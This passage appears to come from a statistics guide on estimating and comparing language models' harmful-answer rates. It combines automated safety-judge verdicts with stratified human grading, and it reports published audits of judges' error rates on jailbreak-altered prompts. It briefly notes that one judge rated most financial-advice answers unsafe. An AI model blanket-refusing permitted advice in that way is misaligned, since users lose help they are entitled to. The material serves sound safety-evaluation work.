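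An exact bound avoids this false certainty. If the pool contained 58 or more harmful answers, a random subsample of 100 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. If all 100 graded answers are harmless, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 57 of the 2,000 answers (2.9%) are harmful. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of graded answers and gives nearly the same limit, 3%.

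The argument also works for the other two cases. If the two models' grades match on all 100 prompts, the grades differ on at most 2.9% of the pool, so the gap lies between −2.9 and +2.9 points. If the judge makes no errors in the subsample, at most 57 of its 2,000 verdicts are wrong. Since it flagged 28 answers, the harmful rate is between 0% and 4.3%. The two invented answers that Arawjo recommends for this situation give a similar upper limit, 4.1%.

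Exact intervals are also available when the subsample contains a few harmful answers. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) compares several methods for rare outcomes. The exact interval always reaches its stated confidence level but is wider than necessary, while the usual normal interval and the Wilson interval can fall short of theirs.

The evaluator can test for a difference between two models with the exact McNemar test. It leaves out prompts on which both models got the same human grade, then calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would be if each remaining prompt were equally likely to favour either model. Six differing prompts that all favour the same model give a p-value of 0.03, and five give 0.06. At a harmful rate of 1%, only about one prompt in 100 differs, so even a completely one-sided result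 would need about 600 graded prompts to reach significance. The test doesn't use the judge, but this loses little when the judge's efficiency factor is only 1.10.

Another approach is to add invented observations to the grades themselves. Adding one harmful and one harmless answer to 100 harmless ones gives an estimated harmful-answer rate of 1/102, or about 1%, with an upper limit of 2.9%. The upper limit is reasonable, but the 1% estimate comes entirely from the invented harmful answer and would be the same if the model never gave a harmful answer. The evaluator should report only the upper limit.

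Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates. To calculate the ranges, they add one invented correct verdict and one invented incorrect verdict to the harmful answers that people graded, and do the same for the harmless answers. They then find the rate of harmful answers that best fits all the data within those ranges. If people found no harmful answers, the range for the true-positive rate is 12.5% to 87.5%, which is suitably wide given the lack of data. If the judge wrongly flagged five of 100 harmless answers, the range for the false-positive rate is about 3% to 9%.

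On a safety dataset, this method had a mean squared error about 9% lower than PPI++ and other standard methods. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence reduced the error by more than 30% when human labels were scarce. In exchange, the evaluator accepts some bias, which Shen and colleagues show depends mostly on the false-positive rate when failures are rare. If the evaluator fixed that rate at 4% when it was really 5%, the estimated harmful rate with enough verdicts would be about 2.2%, more than twice the true 1%. Fixing the true-positive rate at 0.80 when it was really 0.90 would give 1.1%.

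### Measured errors of safety judges

The running example assumes a judge with a 5% false-positive rate, and some real safety judges have much lower rates. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama 2 7B and half from Llama 3 8B, two older open-weight models. The prompts were harmful requests altered to get past the models' safety training. One of the researchers graded every answer and found 48 harmful.

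The evaluators were three safety classifiers, GPT-4o with four different sets of instructions, and a text search that counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a stock refusal phrase. The last column of the table applies the single-model efficiency formula to the two models' combined error counts.

| Evaluator | Llama 2, harmful | Llama 3, harmful | Misses, of 48 harmful | False alarms, of 992 harmless | Efficiency factor, tuned |
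|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grader | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 1.97 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 2.72 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 1.80 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 1.73 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 2.41 |
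| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 2.07 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 2.94 |

A judge can be useful even when harmful answers are rare. Fewer than 5% of the answers were harmful, but seven of the eight evaluators have a factor of at least 1.7 because they wrongly flagged only 0.6% to 2.7% of the harmless ones. The factor for comparing the two models could be lower, since it also depends on the outcome and error correlations.

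Llama Guard 3 and the search for refusal phrases erred mostly by flagging harmless answers, while the HarmBench classifier erred mostly by missing harmful ones. The cutoff also affected the measured rate of harm. When GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5 without stated criteria, counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave an overall rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Two of the evaluators also treated the models differently. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 3 as 2.5 points less harmful than Llama 2, and OpenAI Moderation rated it 4.2 points more harmful. The human grades put it at 0.8 points more harmful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI Moderation's result remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, so a researcher who used only this tool would have reported a difference that the human grades don't support.

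Wan and colleagues traced both errors to particular kinds of answers. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 harmful answers, and 14 of those 16 were to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or reviews. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers. Of these, 32 contained refusal phrases, and most of them were to requests about bombs or other weapons. A model that names the danger when it refuses can therefore get a worse safety score from such a tool than one that refuses in general terms.

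In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found larger errors, mostly in one direction, when they checked the classifier WildGuard against human labels on 1,148 answers that four small models gave to adversarial prompts. The labels recorded whether the model refused, not whether the answer was harmful. WildGuard counted 212 refusals as compliance and only 10 compliant answers as refusals, so the compliance rate was 47.7% by its labels and 30.1% by human labels.

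Two of these models had the same training data and procedure and differed only in the random seed of their initial training. WildGuard gave both a compliance rate of 49.3%, while people gave them 26.7% and 33.9%. The test used only 100 prompts, so some of the 7-point difference in the judge's average error may be chance. In a separate audit of 15 models, WildGuard's accuracy ranged from 78% to 95%, but the intervals overlapped, and Chang and colleagues drew no conclusion about differences between models.

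Some judges miss more harmful answers than they wrongly flag. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 answers and found 26 subtle harms that the judge had missed, compared with about 10 false alarms. An evaluator therefore needs to compare a judge's grades with human grades on similar answers before assuming that the judge's harmful rate is too high or too low.

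The most pessimistic evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels. Schwinn and colleagues attacked four open-weight models with harmful requests and used one judge to select the answers that appeared harmful. People agreed that only 1,437 of these, or 22%, were harmful. They then tested four other judges on 2,746 answers, half of them harmful for every combination of model and attack. On average, these judges did only slightly better than guessing.

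Accuracy depended on which model wrote the answer. When the researchers sent the harmful requests unaltered, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In a balanced set, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, where J is the Youden index, so J was −0.10 for the Llama answers, slightly worse than random, and 0.16 for the Gemma answers. Changing the cutoff would not have helped much, because another judge's scores barely separated harmful from harmless Llama answers at any cutoff.

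These figures overstate how badly the judges would do on a random sample. One judge had already labeled every answer in the audit as harmful, so the set left out most plain refusals, which are easy to grade. It also can't show how many harmful answers that judge missed. The audit does show that judges tend to be wrong about the same answers. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one was right only 17% to 30% of the time in the reported cases, so a panel of judges would not have fixed most of these errors.

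Schwinn and colleagues recommend multiplying the judge's harmful rate by its precision, the share of its flags that people confirm. In one comparison of attacks, this moved the attack with the highest apparent success rate to last place. Like the difference estimator, the method requires a separate correction for each model, but it does not count harmful answers that the judge misses. The difference estimator includes them, which requires people to grade unflagged answers too.

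Errors may also vary by subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges rate answers involving violence and answers giving advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges were generally more consistent on violence. On the advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the other judges, rating most answers unsafe on the grounds that such advice is inappropriate for an LLM to give. The study had no human grades, so it can't show which judges were right, but it suggests that a judge validated on violent content may not be reliable on financial advice.

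### Uncertainty in the human grades

With different graders, the corrected estimate has a different target, and the confidence interval doesn't include that uncertainty.

Mishra and colleagues had two people grade the same 1,050 answers, a set with a higher share of harmful answers than their full collection. One person marked 161 answers harmful (15.3%) and the other marked 103 (9.8%). The judge marked 163, so it overstated the harmful rate by 0.2 percentage points according to the first person's grades and by 5.7 points according to the second's. An evaluator would have found the judge almost unbiased using the first person's grades but seriously biased using the second's. The judge's one-model efficiency factor would also have differed, at about 3.1 with the first grader and 1.9 with the second.

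A grader's general strictness matters less in a comparison of two models if the same person grades both answers to each prompt. If one of these graders had graded only model A and the other only model B, two identical models would have appeared to differ by 5.5 points. The evaluator should therefore give both answers to the same grader, in random order and without the models' names.

Even careful human grading is less reliable when harm is rare. Suppose a large panel's consensus defines which answers are harmful, and a single grader catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones. If the consensus rate is 1%, this grader will report about 1.9%, and the variance of the grades will nearly double. If the consensus rates are 1% for A and 2% for B, the grader will find an average gap of 0.89 percentage points, close to the true gap of 1 point. The measured gap is therefore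 more reliable than either model's measured harmful rate, as long as the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models.

If the human grader is more lenient towards one model's style, the estimated gap between the models includes that bias in full, and more grades from the same person would not remove it. The correction can even make the result worse by replacing an accurate verdict from the automated judge with a biased human one.

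Graders often disagree systematically. When Chang and colleagues' two graders disagreed about whether an answer was a refusal or harmless compliance, the same grader chose refusal in 145 of 152 cases. They settled all 332 of their disagreements by discussion, but the final label matched that grader's in 214 cases and the other's in 102. Discussion produces a single set of labels but does not necessarily remove either grader's bias. Publishing the estimate under each grader's original labels, as Chang and colleagues did for their main comparison, shows readers how much the result depends on the grader.

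How much graders disagree also depends on the type of harm. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people judged the intent behind conversations from a safety benchmark. They did not all agree on 4% of conversations for harassment and 30% for non-violent crime. Borderline answers are also harder to grade. *BabelSafe* (2026) compared individual human labels with the LLM-generated safety labels in its dataset. The two matched for 88% of ordinary test questions but only 73% of answers designed to fall near the limits of the safety policy.

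Some disagreement arises because graders can't check what they read. Wan and colleagues' grader could tell whether a piece of code would work, but might accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. For specialised subjects, the evaluator may need graders with relevant expertise, even if that means a smaller subsample.

Graders also should not see the judge's verdicts. An unsure grader may defer to the judge, which makes the judge's average error look smaller than it is and leaves part of its bias in the corrected estimate. The judge would also appear to agree with graders more often than it does, so the estimated weight would be too large and the interval too narrow.

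## Choosing which answers people grade, and how many

The designs so far give every prompt the same chance of human grading, which wastes much of the graders' time. In the running example, the judge flags neither answer on about 1,585 of the 2,000 prompts, and the human grades differ on only 18 of those. An evaluator can use the judge's verdicts to choose which prompts people grade, as long as the estimate accounts for that choice.

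### Sampling with known, unequal chances

Let πᵢ (pi) be the probability that prompt i enters the human-graded sample. The evaluator sets these probabilities before grading starts, and they can depend on anything known by then, including the judge's verdicts. The correction divides each graded prompt's error by its probability:

estimated gap = Ḡ + (1/N) × Σ (Dᵢ − Gᵢ)/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the graded prompts. A prompt with a 1-in-30 chance of selection therefore stands for 30 prompts. The estimate is unbiased because prompt i contributes (Dᵢ − Gᵢ)/πᵢ with probability πᵢ, which averages to Dᵢ − Gᵢ over repeated draws. If every πᵢ equals n/N, the formula reduces to the paired estimator.

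Kim uses the same weighting and points out that the evaluator chose the selection probabilities and so knows them exactly, whereas in most missing-data problems the analyst has to guess why some values are missing. The estimate therefore stays valid even if the judge predicts human grades badly, as long as every prompt has some chance of selection.

### Four groups of prompts

The simplest way to vary the chances is stratified sampling. The evaluator divides the pool into groups and draws a random sample of fixed size from each. For a comparison of two models, the judge's two verdicts on each prompt give four natural groups. The table shows these groups for the running example with an error correlation of 0.22, assuming that the judge's shared errors fall on prompts where the two human grades match.

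| Judge's verdicts | Prompts in pool | Human grades differ | Standard deviation of D − G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers harmful | 125 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Only A's harmful | 145 | 77 | 0.50 |
| Only B's harmful | 145 | 77 | 0.50 |
| Neither harmful | 1,585 | 18 | 0.11 |

Every prompt in a group has the same G, so the judge's part of the correction cancels within the group. What remains is the average human difference in each group, weighted by the group's share of the pool:

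estimated gap = Σ (N_h/N) × d̄_h,

where N_h is the number of prompts in group h and d̄_h is the average of D among the graded ones. The weight λ has disappeared. If the evaluator samples each group in proportion to its size, the variance in this example equals that of the tuned estimator with the best λ known in advance. The evaluator gets that precision without having to estimate λ from a few dozen grades.

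*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version. For an average, sampling from each group in proportion to its size never gives a higher large-sample variance than using the unstratified estimator with the same λ.

Grouping and correction overlap because both use the same verdicts. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the overlap on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. After they sorted the answers into ten groups by the judge's score, even the best possible linear correction lowered the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%.

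### Neyman allocation

Proportional sampling still sends about 80 of 100 graded prompts to the "neither" group, where the human grades rarely differ. Write W_h for a group's share of the pool, S_h for the standard deviation of D − G within it, and n_h for the number of its prompts that people grade. The variance of the estimated gap is

Σ W_h² S_h² × (1/n_h − 1/N_h).

Grading one more prompt in group h lowers the variance by about W_h²S_h²/n_h². If this reduction were larger in one group than in another, the evaluator could gain by moving a prompt from the second to the first. At the best allocation it is therefore the same in every group, which means that n_h is proportional to W_h × S_h:

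n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_j S_j.

This is Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. It assigns more grading to larger groups and to groups where the error in the difference varies more. For the "neither" group, N_h × S_h is about 169 out of a total of 345, so people grade 49 of its prompts.

| Judge's verdicts | Proportional | Neyman | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers harmful | 6 | 9 | 8 |
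| Only A's harmful | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| Only B's harmful | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| Neither harmful | 80 | 49 | 64 |
| Standard error of the gap | 2.19 points | 1.65 points | 1.75 points |

With Neyman allocation, grading 100 prompts gives an estimate as precise as one from a random human-only sample of about 280. The halfway design keeps about 84% of the reduction in variance and depends less on the assumed standard deviations.

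The formula sometimes assigns a small group more prompts than it contains. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026) handle this by grading the whole group, then reapplying the formula to the other groups with the remaining budget.

The evaluator needs the weights for every figure calculated from such a sample. Because the Neyman sample contains so many flagged answers, people would grade about 20% of model A's sampled answers harmful, twice the true rate, and the judge's false-positive rate on A would appear to be about 14% instead of 5%. Weighting each answer by 1/πᵢ corrects both figures.

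### Why the "neither" group needs grading

Grading very few prompts from the "neither" group would make the estimate less precise, because that group contains the harms the judge missed. If people graded only five of its prompts, each would stand for 317 prompts, and a single missed harm among them would move the estimated gap by about 16 points. The standard error from this group alone would be 3.8 points, which is larger than the standard error from grading 100 random prompts with no judge.

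The evaluator would usually not notice, because about 94% of such samples would contain no prompt on which the human grades differ, and the group would then seem to add no uncertainty.

Leaving out the prompts where the judge flagged neither answer replaces this noise with bias. If A and B are equally harmful, but the judge catches 90% of A's harmful answers and only 60% of B's, most of the harmful answers it misses are B's. An evaluator who graded only the flagged prompts and assumed no difference on the rest would report B as 1.3 points safer than A. Grading more prompts in the other three groups would not remove this bias.

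Even with 49 prompts, there is a 57% chance that none is among the 18 where the grades differ. The usual formula would then put the standard error at about 1.2 points when it is really 1.65. An exact bound, like the one for samples with no harmful answers, reflects the uncertainty better. By that bound, the group could still contain about 90 prompts where the grades differ, enough to shift the gap by 4.6 points if they all favoured the same model.

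The Neyman quotas also assume that the judge misses few harmful answers. If its true-positive rate were 0.60 on both models, the quotas in the table would reduce the variance by only about 2% compared with proportional sampling.

### What stratification has gained in practice

Mozer and colleagues tested stratified sampling on 5,294 essays by young pupils in a randomised trial of a literacy programme. People had scored every essay, so the researchers could check what results they would have got with fewer human scores. ChatGPT scored the essays too leniently, especially those it gave high scores. In the control group, its average overrating rose from 0.46 points among the essays it scored lowest to 1.75 among those it scored highest.

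They divided the essays into four groups by ChatGPT's score and had people grade 30% of each. This lowered the variance by about 22% compared with the difference estimator on a simple random sample, and by about 21% on a second collection of about 26,000 essays. But the comparison was with the untuned estimator. Tuning alone might have produced part of this reduction, because a λ below 1 would also remove some of the error when overrating grows with the score.

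Neyman allocation added little in either case, even though Mozer and colleagues calculated it from the complete human scores, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. The errors varied by similar amounts in most groups. Mozer and colleagues recommend proportional sampling as the default.

Kim reaches a similar conclusion by calculation. With two groups, letting the sampling rates differ reduced the number of human grades needed by up to 12.9% when the judge explained 80% of the variance in one group and 10% in the other. With 60% and 30%, the reduction was barely 2%. These figures assume that human grades vary equally in both groups. The gain is much larger in the running example because the grades there vary unequally. D is almost always zero in the "neither" group, but differs from zero about half the time when the judge flags only one answer.

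Fisch and colleagues found more benefit from unequal sampling. They formed ten groups from the judge's scores, tuned a separate λ in each, and used the judge's stated confidence to guess which groups' human grades would vary most. On a dataset of machine-written summaries, 300 human ratings combined with the judge's scores gave about as narrow an interval as 600 human ratings alone. On galaxy images, the confidence-based allocation narrowed the interval by a further 10 percentage points relative to human labels alone.

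However, using confidence to choose which answers people grade can make the estimate less accurate. Liu and colleagues tried a similar rule on their 19 question-answering systems, with 250 human labels for each. Compared with proportional sampling from the same groups, the rule reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, by up to 49.5%, and increased it for six, by up to 71.7%.

In the best case, the human grades did not vary within the five lowest-scoring groups, so moving labels from them to other groups lost no precision. In the worst case, the judge gave the top-scoring answers a near-certain probability of being good, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, but people had approved only 77% of those answers. The same thing could happen in a safety test if the judge gives confident but wrong scores to a whole class of harmless-looking answers.

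*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) proposes a safeguard against inaccurate confidence scores: mixing targeted sampling with uniform sampling, in proportions that depend on how reliable the scores are. The halfway column in the table is a crude version of this.

Direct evidence on comparisons is less encouraging. In Li's audits of web agents, oversampling the tasks with differing verdicts gave slightly wider intervals than using the tuned estimator with a random sample (14.6 points versus 13.8). Judge errors probably explain this. The judges missed about a quarter of the successes on tasks where the agents' results differed, so many real differences were among the tasks with matching verdicts.

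The best allocation would lower the variance by only about 6% relative to proportional sampling, according to a rough calculation that uses those error rates and assumes independent errors and agents that succeed a quarter of the time. Giving 60% of the grading to tasks with differing verdicts, which make up about a third of the pool, would oversample them enough to raise the variance by 3%.

Quotas that suit scoring each model separately may also be wrong for comparing them. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the confidence-based rule made most systems' individual scores more accurate, but it picked the best of the 19 systems in 97.2% of repetitions, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling. With 100 labels per system, it picked the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling. To compare two models, the evaluator should set one quota for each group, based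 on how much D − G varies there, and have people grade both models' answers to every selected prompt.

Proportional sampling from the four groups is therefore the sensible default. Sampling moderately more of the prompts with differing verdicts is reasonable when earlier human grades show that the judge misses few harmful answers.

### How many prompts to grade

For a random sample, Miller's planning formula for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap Δ (delta) becomes

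n = 2.8² × Var(D) × (1 − ρ²)/Δ²

where n is the number of graded prompts and ρ is the correlation between D and G. Without a judge, ρ is zero. For a 3-point gap in the running example that gives 7.84 × 0.09/0.03², or about 780 prompts. Dividing by the paired efficiency factor of 1.81 lowers this to about 430.

If the evaluator wants only the gap on this pool, the finite-population correction reduces the required sample size from n to n/(1 + n/N). The next table gives the results for the pool of 2,000 and for the wider population of similar prompts.

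| Design | Before finite-population correction | Gap on this pool | Gap in wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only, random sample | 780 | 560 | 780 |
| Tuned estimator, random sample | 430 | 360 | 525 |
| Four groups, Neyman allocation | 260 | 215 | 315 |

The last row is a best case because it assumes the evaluator knows the standard deviation in each group. Proportional sampling from the four groups needs about as many prompts as the tuned estimator.

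Using the judge reduces the grading by 45% before the finite-population correction, but by only about 37% on the pool. The reduction shrinks as people grade more of the pool, because the judge's verdicts help only with ungraded prompts, and fewer of those remain. Li gives a more extreme example, in which two agents have a 5-point gap, their results differ on 25% of tasks, and the judge has a ρ of 0.46. In a pool of 300 tasks, the evaluator needs 217 graded tasks without the judge and 202 with it, a reduction of 7%. To compare the agents on future tasks in general, the evaluator would need 778 without the judge and 613 with it, both more than the pool contains.

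For estimates about the wider population, grading more prompts with the judge can replace some human grading. Doubling the pool to 4,000 would lower the required human-graded sample from 525 to about 475. Kim shows that, however many prompts the judge grades, this requirement can't fall below 1 − ρ² times the sample needed with human grading alone. That limit is about 430 here.

Smaller gaps require more human-graded prompts under every design. Before the finite-population correction, the number required is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a gap of 1.5 points instead of 3 would take four times as many.

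### What a pilot can and can't tell

An evaluator without earlier data can estimate the formula's Var(D) and ρ from a pilot. People grade both models' answers to a random set of prompts, and the evaluator calculates how often the grades differ and how strongly D correlates with G, which gives the efficiency factor. Mozer and colleagues suggest a pilot of 5–10% of the items, or 100 to 200 prompts here.

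Such a pilot gives only a rough answer. If ρ² is 0.45 and the pilot has 100 prompts, the usual approximation for normal data puts the estimate between about 0.30 and 0.59. Those two values correspond to factors of 1.4 and 2.4, and to grading 550 and 325 prompts before the finite-population correction. An evaluator who relied on the highest estimate and graded 325 prompts would have a 68% chance of detecting the gap instead of 80%. Kim warns of the same mistake and recommends planning with a low value of ρ² or checking a range of values.

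The estimate of Var(D) can be just as far off. The pilot should contain about nine prompts on which the human grades differ, but by chance it could easily contain only six. The evaluator would then plan for a third too few prompts, however good the judge is.

Setting Neyman quotas from a small pilot is even more dangerous. In the running example, 40% of random 100-prompt pilots would contain no differing grades in the "neither" group. That group's estimated standard deviation would then be zero, so the formula would assign it no grading, even though it makes up nearly 80% of the pool.

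Economists have studied this problem in experiments, where the groups are the treatment and control arms. Cai and Rafi's *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) shows that quotas from a small pilot can give a higher variance than an equal split, particularly when the arms are about equally variable or the outcome has rare extreme values. The paired difference D resembles such an outcome, since it is almost always 0 and occasionally +1 or −1. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes the loss to pilots that, by chance, greatly underestimate one group's standard deviation, so that group gets too few observations.

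Using a pilot to set the quotas can also bias the final estimate. If a group's pilot grades happen to vary little, the group gets few further prompts, so those unusual grades carry more weight in its average. Liu and colleagues tested this by spending about a fifth of the labels on a pilot. Simply averaging all the labels in each group gave a bias of up to 1.8 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. The quotas learned from the pilot were also less accurate than the confidence-based ones for all 19 systems.

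Averaging learned and confidence-based quotas reduced the error for 17 of the 19, but the intervals still contained the true value too rarely, 88% to 94% of the time. An evaluator who fixes the quotas before seeing any pilot grades avoids these problems and can count the pilot prompts towards the final sample.

### Keeping judge development separate

People's grades can be used to improve the judge, plan the sample, or correct the final estimate. As when estimating a single model's score, the grades used for the correction must not also have been used to improve the judge, or the correction will be too small.

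Arawjo notes that tools for building LLM judges rarely separate the data used to align a judge from the data used to validate it. Pilot grades are useful for improving the judge, but after that use they overstate ρ, so the evaluator needs a fresh check before planning the sample with them. The evaluator should therefore settle the judge's version and instructions, the groups, the quotas and any preset λ before people grade the final sample. If λ has to come from data, Li suggests tuning it on a separate pilot.

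The groups must also stay as they were when the evaluator drew the sample. If the judge changes afterwards, the correction can use the new version's verdicts, as long as the new version regrades the whole pool and the evaluator didn't tune it on the sampled grades. But the selection probabilities still come from the old verdicts.

### What to report

A reader should be able to tell what the comparison measured and recalculate the estimate. The report should include:

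- the estimated gap with its 95% interval, and whether the interval is for the fixed pool or for similar prompts in general
- the human rubric, the number of graders per answer, how often they disagreed, and whether they could see the model's name or the judge's verdict
- the size of the pool, the number of prompts graded by people, and the selection probability or quota for each group
- the judge's exact version, instructions and dates of use, and which human grades the evaluator used to develop it
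- the estimator, the value of λ and where it came from, and the method for the interval
- the judge's raw gap and the human-only estimate, with a statement of which result the evaluator had chosen in advance as the main one
- the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates on each model, weighted for the sampling design and with the number of graded answers behind them

Li recommends publishing the last item for every new version of a model, because it shows readers whether the judge treated the two versions differently. In the running example, with 360 randomly chosen prompts, the main result would read: "On these 2,000 prompts, model B's harmful rate was 3.0 percentage points higher than model A's (95% interval 0.9 to 5.1)."
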